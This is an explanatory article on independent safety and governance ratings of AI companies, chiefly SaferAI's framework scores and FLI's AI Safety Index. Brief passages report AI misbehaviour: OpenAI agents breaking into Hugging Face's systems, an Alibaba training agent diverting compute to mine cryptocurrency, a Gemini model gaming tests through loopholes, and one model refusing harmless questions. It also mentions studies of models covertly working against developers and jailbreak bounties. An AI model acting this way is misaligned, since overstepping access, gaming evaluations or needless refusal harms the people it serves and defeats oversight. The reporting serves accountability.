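# Independent safety and governance ratings of AI companies: how they are made, checked and used for accountability

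## What the ratings are and who publishes them

Independent safety and governance ratings of AI companies are published scores or grades for how a developer manages the risks of its AI systems. An outside body makes the rating, and the company does not pay for it. A few non-profit organisations and university groups have issued such ratings since 2023. The ratings cover, for example, the tests a company runs before releasing a model, the conditions under which it has promised to stop, and the protection it gives employees who report a danger.

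The broadest of these ratings comes from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies for the fourth edition, FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July 2026, and no company scored above a C+. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points on the American grade-point scale, where an A+ is worth 4.3 and an F is worth 0. OpenAI had 2.28, which is a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the text, and Google DeepMind had 2.01, a C. Meta got a D+, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France failed. For the previous edition, FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the panel graded eight companies and failed none.

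These grades are judgements on companies. Mistral received an F after panel members read what it and others had made public about its practices and found very little that met their standards. Neither that F nor Anthropic's C+ shows whether the company's chatbot will give a particular customer a dangerous answer. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) makes the same point for corporate buyers, that a strong governance score does not show how a model will resist attacks in a specific deployment.

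### Ratings, audits, certificates and benchmarks

A rating differs from an audit in that a rater works mostly from public information, while an auditor is an outsider with access to the company's internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a "frontier" developer (one whose models are at or near the state of the art) as rigorous third-party verification of its safety and security claims, combined with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both parts require deep access to non-public information: model internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff.

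Audits differ in how much they can establish, and Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to mark the difference. At the lower levels the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level one and consider levels three and four not yet feasible. Even auditors must therefore take a good deal on trust today, and raters must take more. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot verify individual company claims and must assume that official reports are truthful.

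After its agents broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026, OpenAI arranged outside evaluations that are much closer to audits than the ratings are. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, these evaluators get saved versions of models in training, source code, training data and conversations with the engineers responsible. Apollo will study whether a model could covertly work against its developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch it. No rater has this kind of access. But the evaluators work under contracts with the company they are examining, and Brundage and colleagues warn that such contracts can let developers substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

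A certificate is a yes-or-no declaration by an authorised body that a product or an organisation meets a written standard, and the body can usually withdraw it later. Certification requires an agreed standard and somebody to supervise the certifiers, and frontier AI has little of either so far. Brundage and colleagues call the standards for outside assessment nascent, and they propose an accreditation programme for auditors and a body with the power to revoke accreditation. Raters need no accreditation, so anyone can draw up a list of indicators (the specific things a rating covers, such as whether a whistleblowing policy is public) and publish scores. Readers therefore have to examine the rater as well as the companies it rates.

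Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks that testers run on a model. They score individual models, and one company's models can have very different results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports some results from a tracker of 17 benchmarks launched by the AI safety start-up Gray Swan. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest model to hijack through instructions hidden in the material it processes, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time. A separate test measured whether models exploit loopholes to score well without doing the task, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so at a rate of 62.8%. Neither result shows who at Google can stop a release. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that measurement in AI has concentrated on the technology and neglected the companies whose decisions shape it.

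Company ratings and model benchmarks overlap somewhat. FLI groups its 37 indicators into six domains, each with its own grade. In the Current Harms domain, four of the nine indicators are results on safety benchmarks, so the panel bases part of a company's letter grade on its models' scores.

### What the raters read

The central document is the safety framework, a company's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September.

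Most frameworks are built around an if-then promise. OpenAI's, for example, has a "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk, which a model reaches if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A framework may also describe how the company will test for the capability, how it will protect the model's weights (the trained parameters, whose theft would amount to stealing the model), when it would halt development, and who inside the company makes these decisions.

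Much of this material exists because of the Seoul commitments. At the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges that included publishing a safety framework, and four more joined afterwards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. For the first time raters had a body of documents on the same subject, written for roughly the same purpose, from a dozen competitors. Earlier efforts had less to go on. When the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge scored companies' safety policies against a British government list of best practice, Google DeepMind got 75% and lost points because it had not yet published its policy on scaling up capabilities responsibly. (That 75% cannot be set beside FLI's C, since the list, the date and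 the scale all differ.)

METR's document compares companies by recording which topics each policy covers, but it gives no marks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria for SaferAI, a French non-profit. METR found all nine of the common elements it looked for in the policies of six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft), but Stelling and colleagues gave their top scorer, Anthropic, 34% and the median company 18%. METR also found "accountability", by which it means an intention to set up oversight, in all twelve policies, but Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies zero for internal audit.

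The two results are compatible because METR checked whether a subject comes up, while SaferAI's staff asked much narrower questions about what the company had committed to. A company's defenders will cite the first kind of result and its critics the second, and both kinds are accurate.

A framework describes what a company intends to do with its models in general. A system card, which some developers call a model card, reports the tests the company ran on one model, the results, and the safeguards it added. Raters who want evidence of practice have to rely on these cards, but the company writes them too. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety work. Relying on company disclosures also limits what raters can measure. Companies rarely disclose how much they spend on protecting model weights against theft, so FLI has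 no indicator for this spending, even though it is important.

Raters also use narrower policies, such as those on whistleblowing or user privacy, and companies' answers to their questions. In April 2026, FLI sent companies a 35-question survey. Nearly half the questions were about whistleblowing, a subject on which only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a policy. Five of the nine companies completed the survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. Not responding directly lowers a company's score, since taking part is one of FLI's indicators, and leaves the panel with less to read. The Transparency Index asks companies for a full report on their own practices. For six of the thirteen companies in its latest edition, Wan and colleagues had to gather the information themselves.

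Besides material from the companies, FLI's panel saw press investigations and benchmark results from outside laboratories. FLI credits journalists with revealing practices that companies had not disclosed.

### The schemes

Five schemes each score several developers. Country indices, such as the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), are a separate category that measures national policy and civil society.

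| Scheme | First and latest edition | What it scores | Companies | Scale | Who decides | Maintained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index (Stanford and other universities) | October 2023; December 2025 (third) | Public disclosure about a company and its flagship model | 13 | 0 to 100 points | The research team, after exchanges with companies | Yes; no 2026 edition by mid-October 2026 |
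| SaferAI ratings | October 2024; updated July 2026 | Published safety frameworks | 12 in the 2025 paper | 0 to 100% | SaferAI's staff | Yes |
| FLI AI Safety Index | December 2024; July 2026 (fourth) | Company practice in six domains | 9 | A+ to F (4.3 to 0) | Seven outside experts | Yes, twice a year |
| AI Lab Watch | Running website; last updated September 2025 | Work to avert catastrophic risks | Leading developers | Scores | Zach Stein-Perlman | No update for over a year |
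| UC Berkeley assessment | April 2026 | Risk management against a list of high-priority practices | 4 | Degree of alignment with the practices | Berkeley assessors | Too new to tell |

The Transparency Index is the oldest of the ratings. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still described the third edition as current in October 2026 and called the index annual. But nineteen months passed between the second and third editions, so a year without a new one isn't evidence that the team has stopped publishing the index.

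SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024. It published a second round in July 2025, by then using the 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began with six companies and a top grade of C, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes IEEE Spectrum. FLI dates its most recent update to July 2026, and its home page still lists the Summer 2026 edition as the current index.

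Zach Stein-Perlman alone produced AI Lab Watch, which evaluated in technical detail what leading companies do to avert catastrophic risks from advanced AI. He also ran a companion site, AISafetyClaims.org, and stopped updating both in September 2025. AI Lab Watch's scores therefore predate a generation of models and several rewritten frameworks.

FLI's index still uses AI Lab Watch's record of the safety research that companies publish, adding newer papers and missing companies. FLI also borrows SaferAI's indicators and underlying evidence for its Safety Frameworks domain, but its own panel does the scoring. Anthropic ranks first both with SaferAI and in FLI's Safety Frameworks domain, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than two separate investigations would give, because both sets of scorers used the same indicators and much of the same evidence.

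The Berkeley assessment is the newcomer most similar to the established schemes. According to eWeek, it compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta with high-priority practices for general-purpose AI, found varying levels of alignment and called for stronger documentation. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October 2026, covers only OpenAI and grades the company on the agreement it signed with California's attorney general a year earlier, which let it restructure. The criteria are unusually concrete. For example, the agreement required one additional non-overlapping director within a year, and OpenAI appointed one. But the report card reads as a campaign document in the form of a rating, because it states before giving any grades that nobody could realistically have expected OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit.

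### Four questions to put to any rating

A reader who sees a score in a headline needs to know what the rater scored, what evidence it used, who decided the score, and what follows from the result.

Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) explains that the index deliberately rates transparency, not corporate responsibility. A company can therefore score highly despite bad conduct if it discloses that conduct. For example, a company that discloses that it fails to pay its workers a living wage earns the point for disclosing it.

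Each rating takes into account documents and events from a particular period, called its evidence window. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, probably the most discussed safety failure of the year. FLI's score of 2.28 for OpenAI does not reflect this incident because its evidence window closed on June 3.

The schemes differ in how much they leave to the raters' judgement. FLI's experts weigh the indicators within a domain as they see fit. SaferAI fixes the weights in advance and publishes its reasoning for each score, so outsiders can check and dispute individual scores. All of AI Lab Watch's ratings reflect one author's view of what matters.

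Ratings affect companies mostly indirectly, since a rater cannot fine a company or block a model's release. Stelling and colleagues expect ratings to work through reputation, which affects hiring and relations with regulators, and through the investors, customers, campaigners and legislators who can use the findings. Legal penalties are tied to the documents on which the ratings are based. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation of the company's own framework, although what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

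## Scoring a written safety framework, criterion by criterion

SaferAI rates each company only on its published safety framework. It doesn't count system cards, research papers or press reports, even relevant ones. For its first ratings, in October 2024, its staff read everything a company had made public. Stelling and colleagues explain that SaferAI stopped doing this because a framework is a standing commitment, while a system card or a paper may record something the company did only once. Large companies also publish far more than small ones, which could tilt a broader comparison in their favour, and system cards vary in depth even between two models from the same developer.

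In 2022 Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find dangers that nobody has listed in advance. SaferAI found no commitment to this in Anthropic's framework and gave the company 0% on that criterion. An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic still does this kind of testing or only tried it once.

Under this rule, a company that works carefully but writes little down will score badly, and one without a framework gets no score. Mistral and five others had signed the Seoul commitments without publishing a framework, so they are missing from the sample, as is every Chinese developer.

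### From 65 criteria to one percentage

The criteria come from an earlier paper by SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, and others, who adapted risk management from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance to frontier AI. Banks, for instance, have long had board risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors, and SaferAI looks for all of these at AI companies. Stelling and colleagues sort the 65 criteria into four dimensions, each of which makes up a quarter of the total:

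- Risk identification covers the dangers a company looks for, and how it would notice one that isn't on its list.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it would accept, and the measured point at which it must act.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves and the checks that they still work.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who inspects the result.

SaferAI also weights the criteria within each dimension, using its own judgement of what matters most. A policy of halting development when safeguards fall short counts for 20% of its group of criteria, and that group counts for 65% of a dimension worth 25% of the total score, so the policy determines 3.25% of the total. Having an executive risk officer determines about 0.8%.

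Each criterion has a checklist, and the scorers choose one of seven values. A company gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it and 25% for partial treatment with few details. A structured approach with important gaps gets 50%, and substantial detail with minor gaps gets 75%. Comprehensive treatment gets 90%, and exemplary treatment gets 100%. The steps are smaller at the ends because SaferAI thinks it takes more precision to distinguish no mention from a passing mention than to distinguish two middling answers.

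Companies can earn marks on some criteria in two ways. On security against theft of the model, for example, a company normally scores by describing its measures and giving evidence that they are sufficient. It can also score by having a strong process for outside verification, and SaferAI uses whichever score is higher.

One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the dimensions, and another did it for governance. Two more researchers then reviewed every score, looking for weak reasoning and for similar text that had received different scores. With twelve companies and 65 criteria, there were 780 scores. SaferAI publishes each one with the passages it relies on, the reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, which together run to over 100,000 words. The scorers concede that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage is "partially" or "moderately" adequate.

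### Why "may" costs marks

SaferAI gives a lower score for "we may consider" than for "we will". If a company writes down, before a danger arises, what it will do, then its staff, regulators and the public can examine the plan and later check whether the company followed it, but they have very little to check if the company only wrote what it may do.

Two companies rewrote their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them, and both lost points for weaker commitments. In February 2025, xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately". By August it had dropped the testing commitment and wrote only that "we may notify". SaferAI lowered several of its scores, including those for outside verification and escalation procedures. Google DeepMind first wrote that its safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) "will be updated"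 through red-teaming and revised threat models. The next version said safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". This change helped lower the company's score for monitoring safeguards to 50%, which is still the joint highest on that criterion.

Hedged wording lowers a score without reducing it to zero, and the reduction is sometimes hard to see. On the criterion about halting development, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" at its highest capability threshold, while xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Stelling and colleagues call xAI's version heavily hedged, yet both companies get 50%. OpenAI lost marks for a different reason, because it does not address withdrawing a model it has already deployed. The only scores between 0% and 100% are 25%, 50% and 75%, so quite different faults can lead to the same score.

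### Risk tolerance and the two kinds of indicator

Risk analysis and evaluation is the hardest dimension for companies. It depends on three terms from older industries. A company's *risk tolerance* is the most risk it is willing to accept, ideally stated as a probability and a size of harm. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.

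Nobody can measure that chance directly before releasing a model, so the company needs indirect indicators. A *key risk indicator* is a measurable sign of how dangerous the model has become, such as whether it can reliably solve professional-level hacking exercises. A *key control indicator* is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work, such as the share of jailbreaks (attempts to trick the model into doing what it would normally refuse) that succeed.

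The company then links the two. For example, it might promise that once a model can solve the professional hacking exercises, fewer than 1% of jailbreaks will succeed. It also has to trace how an attacker would get from the model to causing damage, and use that to explain why 1% is low enough to stay within the $500 million tolerance. If it can't get the jailbreak success rate below 1%, it stops until it can.

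No company in the sample has written anything this complete. OpenAI sets a numerical risk threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches it if a generation's worth of model improvement takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. SaferAI gave this 25% because it wants numbers for every risk. Google DeepMind scored 50% for numerical thresholds on security because it ties its capability levels to graded security levels from the research organisation RAND. No company scored above 10% for numerical thresholds on misuse safeguards, such as a maximum jailbreak rate.

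### One criterion, two companies

Criterion 2.1.1.1 is titled "Risk tolerance is at least qualitatively defined for all risks". Its checklist requires a company to state clearly the maximum risk it will accept in each risk domain. The company can do this by describing a scenario, without giving numbers.

Meta got 75%, the highest score. Its framework lists "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent" for each domain. One cyber risk entry is "Widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations via scaled long-form fraud and scams", which is specific enough that a reader can picture the event and debate whether it has happened.

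Google DeepMind got 10%. It ties its capability thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defines neither "heightened" nor "severe". For misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, it describes its thresholds as exploratory and says "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria". The company has acknowledged the idea of an acceptable level of risk but doesn't say what that level is.

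xAI came in between, with 50%. Its line for misuse is the most concrete of the three, at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. But it set no tolerance for losing control of a model, and the criterion covers all risks.

Meta's 75% looks generous. A list of outcomes to prevent doesn't specify how likely such an outcome may become before Meta would hold back a model, which is the main purpose of a tolerance. SaferAI covers probability under the next criterion, where Meta gets 10% and Google DeepMind 0%. Criterion 2.1.1.1 carries about 2.3% of the total weight, so the 65-point gap between the two companies adds 1.5 points to Meta's overall score relative to Google DeepMind's. That is more than Meta's final lead of one point, and other raters rank Google DeepMind above Meta.

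### The results and the peer ceiling

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
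| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The overall score is the unweighted average of the four dimensions. Anthropic's scores of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% average 34.25%, which rounds to 34%. Its lead over OpenAI comes mostly from governance, while OpenAI scores higher on identification and analysis.

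This method does not reproduce every subtotal. Meta scored 50%, 0% and 25% on the three criteria for key risk indicators, which are weighted 45%, 45% and 10%. The weighted average is 25%, but the published subtotal is 33%. The discrepancy changes Meta's total by less than half a point, which still matters when companies finish one point apart.

The bottom row is the peer ceiling, the score SaferAI calculates, using the usual weights, for a hypothetical company that adopted the best provision found at any of the twelve on every criterion. It is three times the median and 20 points above Anthropic's score. Once a competitor has published a stronger commitment, it is harder for other companies to argue, as they often do, that such a commitment would be impractical or premature.

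The ceiling is most informative in governance, where it reaches 75% against a median of 20%. Without any new science, a company could copy G42's management risk committee (90%), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (90%), Microsoft's named owners for each risk (75%) and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board (75%). In risk analysis the ceiling is only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suspect that the methods may not exist yet.

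The 54% figure warrants some caution. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five that led in model capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Such companies may find it easy to promise things that they face little pressure to carry out. Several of the top governance scores belong to G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI helped to write, as the paper discloses. Because the figure is built from the highest score on each criterion, a single generous score can raise it. Adding a company can also raise it but never lower it, so the ceiling could rise in a later edition even if none of the original twelve changed its framework.

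### What nearly every framework lacks

Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on looking for unknown risks, and the other three got 10% or less. Most companies monitor two to four categories of risk, usually drawn from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control, and describe no process for finding dangers outside those categories. In an earlier version of its framework, OpenAI included a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories and admitted that its existing list was almost certainly incomplete.

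Meta scored highest on setting a risk tolerance as a whole, with 22%. Scores were low partly because of missing probabilities and partly because almost no company describes how it arrived at its tolerance or any consultation with regulators or the public. The best score for consultation was Google DeepMind's 10%, for mentioning research and industry forums.

Eight companies scored 0% for an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant training and deployment decisions and oversees the policy. It didn't score higher because the framework is unclear about whether this officer makes the decisions or challenges them. Banks and other older industries separate these two jobs so that the person who wants to launch a product doesn't also judge whether it is safe.

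Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, for a sentence placing its framework under the company's general "independent internal audit". Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether those auditors would examine the risks of AI models or only check whether staff had followed the procedure. External audit is more common, but Anthropic limits its outside compliance reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer working to those terms could confirm that Anthropic had run its tests on time but would have no mandate to judge whether the tests were good.

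### Is the benchmark too strict?

A company could fairly object that SaferAI is comparing a young field with industries that learned from decades of accidents. The rules on risk tolerance best support this objection. SaferAI splits the definition of a tolerance into three equal criteria, and two of them require probabilities. A company that describes its limits perfectly in words but gives no numbers can therefore get no more than a third of the marks for the definition. It might well leave them out of honesty, because any figure it gave for the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic would be close to invented.

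Stelling and colleagues accept most of the premise. They call the criteria "an aspirational benchmark" and say that low scores may be natural at this stage. They chose the benchmark because regulators and investors may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. They also argue that AI developers cannot count on learning from accidents as aviation did, since some of the harms could be irreversible or global.

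This is a good reason to measure the distance, but it gives little support for reading 34% as a failed exam, as newspaper readers will tend to do. Comparisons between companies, and between each company and the peer ceiling, are safer to rely on than the percentages.

Immature science also can't explain all of the low scores. Every company scored 0% on the criterion that asks for a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. A company could make that commitment now without solving any research problem.

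SaferAI is lenient in another respect, because it checks whether a commitment is present but has no way to check whether the commitment is any good. A company can earn marks for clearly defined capability thresholds even if they are too high to catch a dangerous model. It can also earn marks for promising an annual audit, then hire an auditor who lacks the expertise or independence to find problems.

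### Three sets of scores and a replaced policy

SaferAI's results from different years are only partly comparable. SaferAI graded the first round out of 5. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, which introduced that system, reported that every company scored far below the "strong" band, above 4. Chow reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that xAI did worst.

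In the second round, in July 2025, SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both dropped since 2024, and OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind for second place. The drops alone don't show that the two companies had become less careful, because SaferAI had stopped counting research papers and system cards between the rounds. That change could lower the score of a company that publishes a lot of research even if its framework had stayed the same.

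The paper's scores are slightly later and are based on the same 65 criteria. Anthropic and Meta each lost a point. xAI lost two, which fits the weaker wording of its August framework. Google DeepMind also rewrote its framework but stayed at 20%, presumably because gains on some criteria offset losses on others.

Anthropic's 34% applies to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. The company replaced that version in February 2026, after SaferAI's assessment closed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the earlier versions, Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic justified the new version mainly as a response to a collective action problem, arguing that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. Stelling and colleagues note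 that the revision removed the unilateral pause commitments, and that Anthropic, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, explained its reasons at length.

The paper gives no score for version 3, but its published weights allow a rough estimate of part of it. Anthropic scored 50% on the criterion about halting development. If that score fell to zero and nothing else changed, Anthropic's total would drop by about 1.6 points, just enough to put OpenAI first.

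Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has sections on regular risk reports and on external review, including how Anthropic selects the reviewers and what access they get. These sections could earn marks on several criteria where the old version was weak. But SaferAI's rule is to read only the framework, so its scorers will miss Anthropic's detailed reasoning if the company now puts it in separate risk reports.

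In July 2026, a Future of Life Institute panel graded companies' safety frameworks using indicators borrowed from SaferAI. These grades are the nearest substitute for a new SaferAI score. Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The panel doesn't use SaferAI's weights, so its grades can't be converted into percentages. Although Anthropic got the best grade, the institute recommended that it reverse changes it had made in version 3.0 of its framework.

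## Grading a whole company with an expert panel

SaferAI's scorers read one document per company and work through a checklist. For the AI Safety Index, staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) instead collect whatever they can find about a company, including lawsuits, military contracts and test results, and seven experts then decide what grade the company deserves. The index can therefore cover things that SaferAI leaves out, such as whether a company's chatbot has harmed anyone. But outsiders can rarely trace a grade back to particular evidence.

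### How a company gets its grade

For the Summer 2026 edition, FLI's staff chose companies partly by their position on 11 April 2026 on Arena, a website that ranks AI models by users' votes. They also considered whether a company was still investing in frontier systems, and their rules require at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral is the only European company in the index. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the staff kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment.

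The staff then gathered public documents, press reports and benchmark results, and sent the companies the survey. Besides whistleblowing, it asks about the company's safety teams, outside testing before release and the internal use of new models. This year FLI also asked what financial, governance and commercial ties each outside evaluator has to the company. xAI did not respond, for the first time since the index began.

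All of this goes into grading sheets, one for each of six domains. For every indicator, the sheet has a definition, an explanation of why it matters, any related legal provisions, and a table of the evidence on all nine companies. The sheets also explain Chinese regulation, so panel members don't judge Chinese companies by American norms.

The seven panel members are volunteers. Five are university researchers in AI, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. The other two are Robert Trager, who studies international governance at Oxford and is new to the panel, and Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth advocacy group Encode. Each member grades only the domains that match their expertise.

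Each panel member gives each company one letter grade per domain. FLI supplies a short description of each grade. In Risk Assessment, a C means partial assessments with little external input, and an F means no credible assessment. These standards are absolute, so all nine companies could pass or fail. Individual indicators are not graded and have no fixed weights.

FLI then converts the letter grades to numbers, averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, and averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. Because the domains count equally, the four governance indicators together count as much toward the total as the ten on information sharing. FLI keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

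### The six domains and their 37 indicators

| Domain | Number | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities; methods for drawing those capabilities out; trials of whether a model helps people cause harm; independent review of the tests; outside testing before release; bug bounties |
| Current Harms | 9 | Four sets of benchmarks; protection of safeguards against fine-tuning; watermarking; user privacy; safety incidents and the company's response; military use |
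| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Risk identification; risk analysis and evaluation; risk treatment; risk governance |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy for extreme risks; monitoring and control of models used internally; published safety research; support for outside researchers |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure and mandate; openness of the whistleblowing policy; its quality; reporting culture and track record |
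| Information Sharing | 10 | Publication of system prompts; publication of behaviour specifications; G7 reporting; the EU code of practice; the Seoul commitments; FLI's survey; a statement on superintelligence; incident reporting; openness about extreme risks; engagement with regulation |

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, which can remove its safety behaviour. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a company gives its chatbot, and a behaviour specification is a longer document on how the model should behave.

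Bug bounties are a good example of what a panel member has to work with. A company with a bug bounty pays outsiders who find a flaw and report it. FLI is mainly interested in flaws in a model's behaviour, such as jailbreaks, and much less in ordinary software bugs. Its grading sheet describes three quite different programmes:

- Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, a single method that defeats its safeguards across many requests. The programme is private, covers harmful biological questions as well as security flaws, and requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement.
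- Meta pays between $500 and $30,000, and anyone can take part, but the programme for its AI covers only privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data from a model.
- xAI pays for conventional security flaws, with critical ones averaging $7,500 to $20,000. It explicitly excludes model behaviour and AI safety issues.

Anthropic's bug bounty programme fits the definition well, Meta's fits it in part and xAI's hardly at all. But the panel doesn't grade the programmes separately. Each reviewer considers this evidence alongside five other indicators and gives a single letter grade for Risk Assessment, and the grade descriptions don't mention bug bounties. Anthropic received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. If xAI opened its programme to jailbreaks, nobody could calculate the effect on its grade, whereas SaferAI's published weights allow this kind of calculation.

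Two of the six indicators in this domain could not separate the companies. FLI found no independent review of any company's safety evaluations. No company had run a human uplift trial on its current flagship model, though Anthropic had run such trials on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. These trials compare what people can do with and without the model. The differences in Risk Assessment therefore come from the other four indicators.

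### Benchmarks, incidents and military use

Current Harms is the domain furthest from SaferAI's approach, because it deals with results and leaves promises aside. It uses four sets of benchmarks:

- HELM Safety, from Stanford, combines five tests, which cover jailbreaks, social bias and whether a model can avoid harm without refusing harmless questions.
- AIR-Bench, also from Stanford, measures how often a model refuses when it should, using 5,694 tests in 314 risk categories drawn from regulations and company policies.
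- TrustLLM covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness.
- The Center for AI Safety's dashboard has six tests, including how easily attackers can hijack an AI agent and whether a model lies under pressure.

The results don't follow the overall ranking. On HELM Safety, Alibaba's Qwen came first with 0.98 out of 1. On AIR-Bench, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 came first with 0.94, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (0.93) and well ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (0.86). Anthropic led on TrustLLM and on the dashboard, and Mistral came last on all four. GLM may have led AIR-Bench partly because it refuses too much. It scored 0.46, the lowest of any model, on the HELM test that penalises refusing harmless questions.

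Some of Google's averages in the sheet don't match the underlying scores. FLI gives Gemini 3.1 Pro an average of 0.87 on HELM Safety, but this covers only four of the five tests. Gemini scored 0.00 on the fifth, a test of social bias, and including it would lower the average to 0.70, close to Mistral's 0.67. The bias test accepts only exact matches, so Gemini may have answered in the wrong format. If so, leaving out the zero is reasonable, but the sheet doesn't explain the omission. Gemini's listed AIR-Bench average of 0.77 is too low to be the average of its four category scores, which range from 0.81 to 0.85.

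No results on the four benchmarks were available for Meta's Muse Spark model, so Meta's grade in this domain depends on the other five indicators. Different domains can also cover different models from the same company. For xAI, the benchmark results come from Grok 4.3, while the evidence on dangerous capabilities comes from Grok 4.1.

FLI added two indicators to this domain in 2026. One, "Major Safety Incidents & Response", records publicly reported incidents involving a company's AI products and how the company responded. The entry for xAI includes an estimate that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in under two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children. xAI first blamed users and later announced restrictions, but journalists found that people could still make such images in the standalone Grok app. The entry for Alibaba describes an AI agent in training that, without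 being instructed to, connected to an outside address and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. Alibaba's researchers disclosed the episode themselves, and reviewers gave the company credit for its response.

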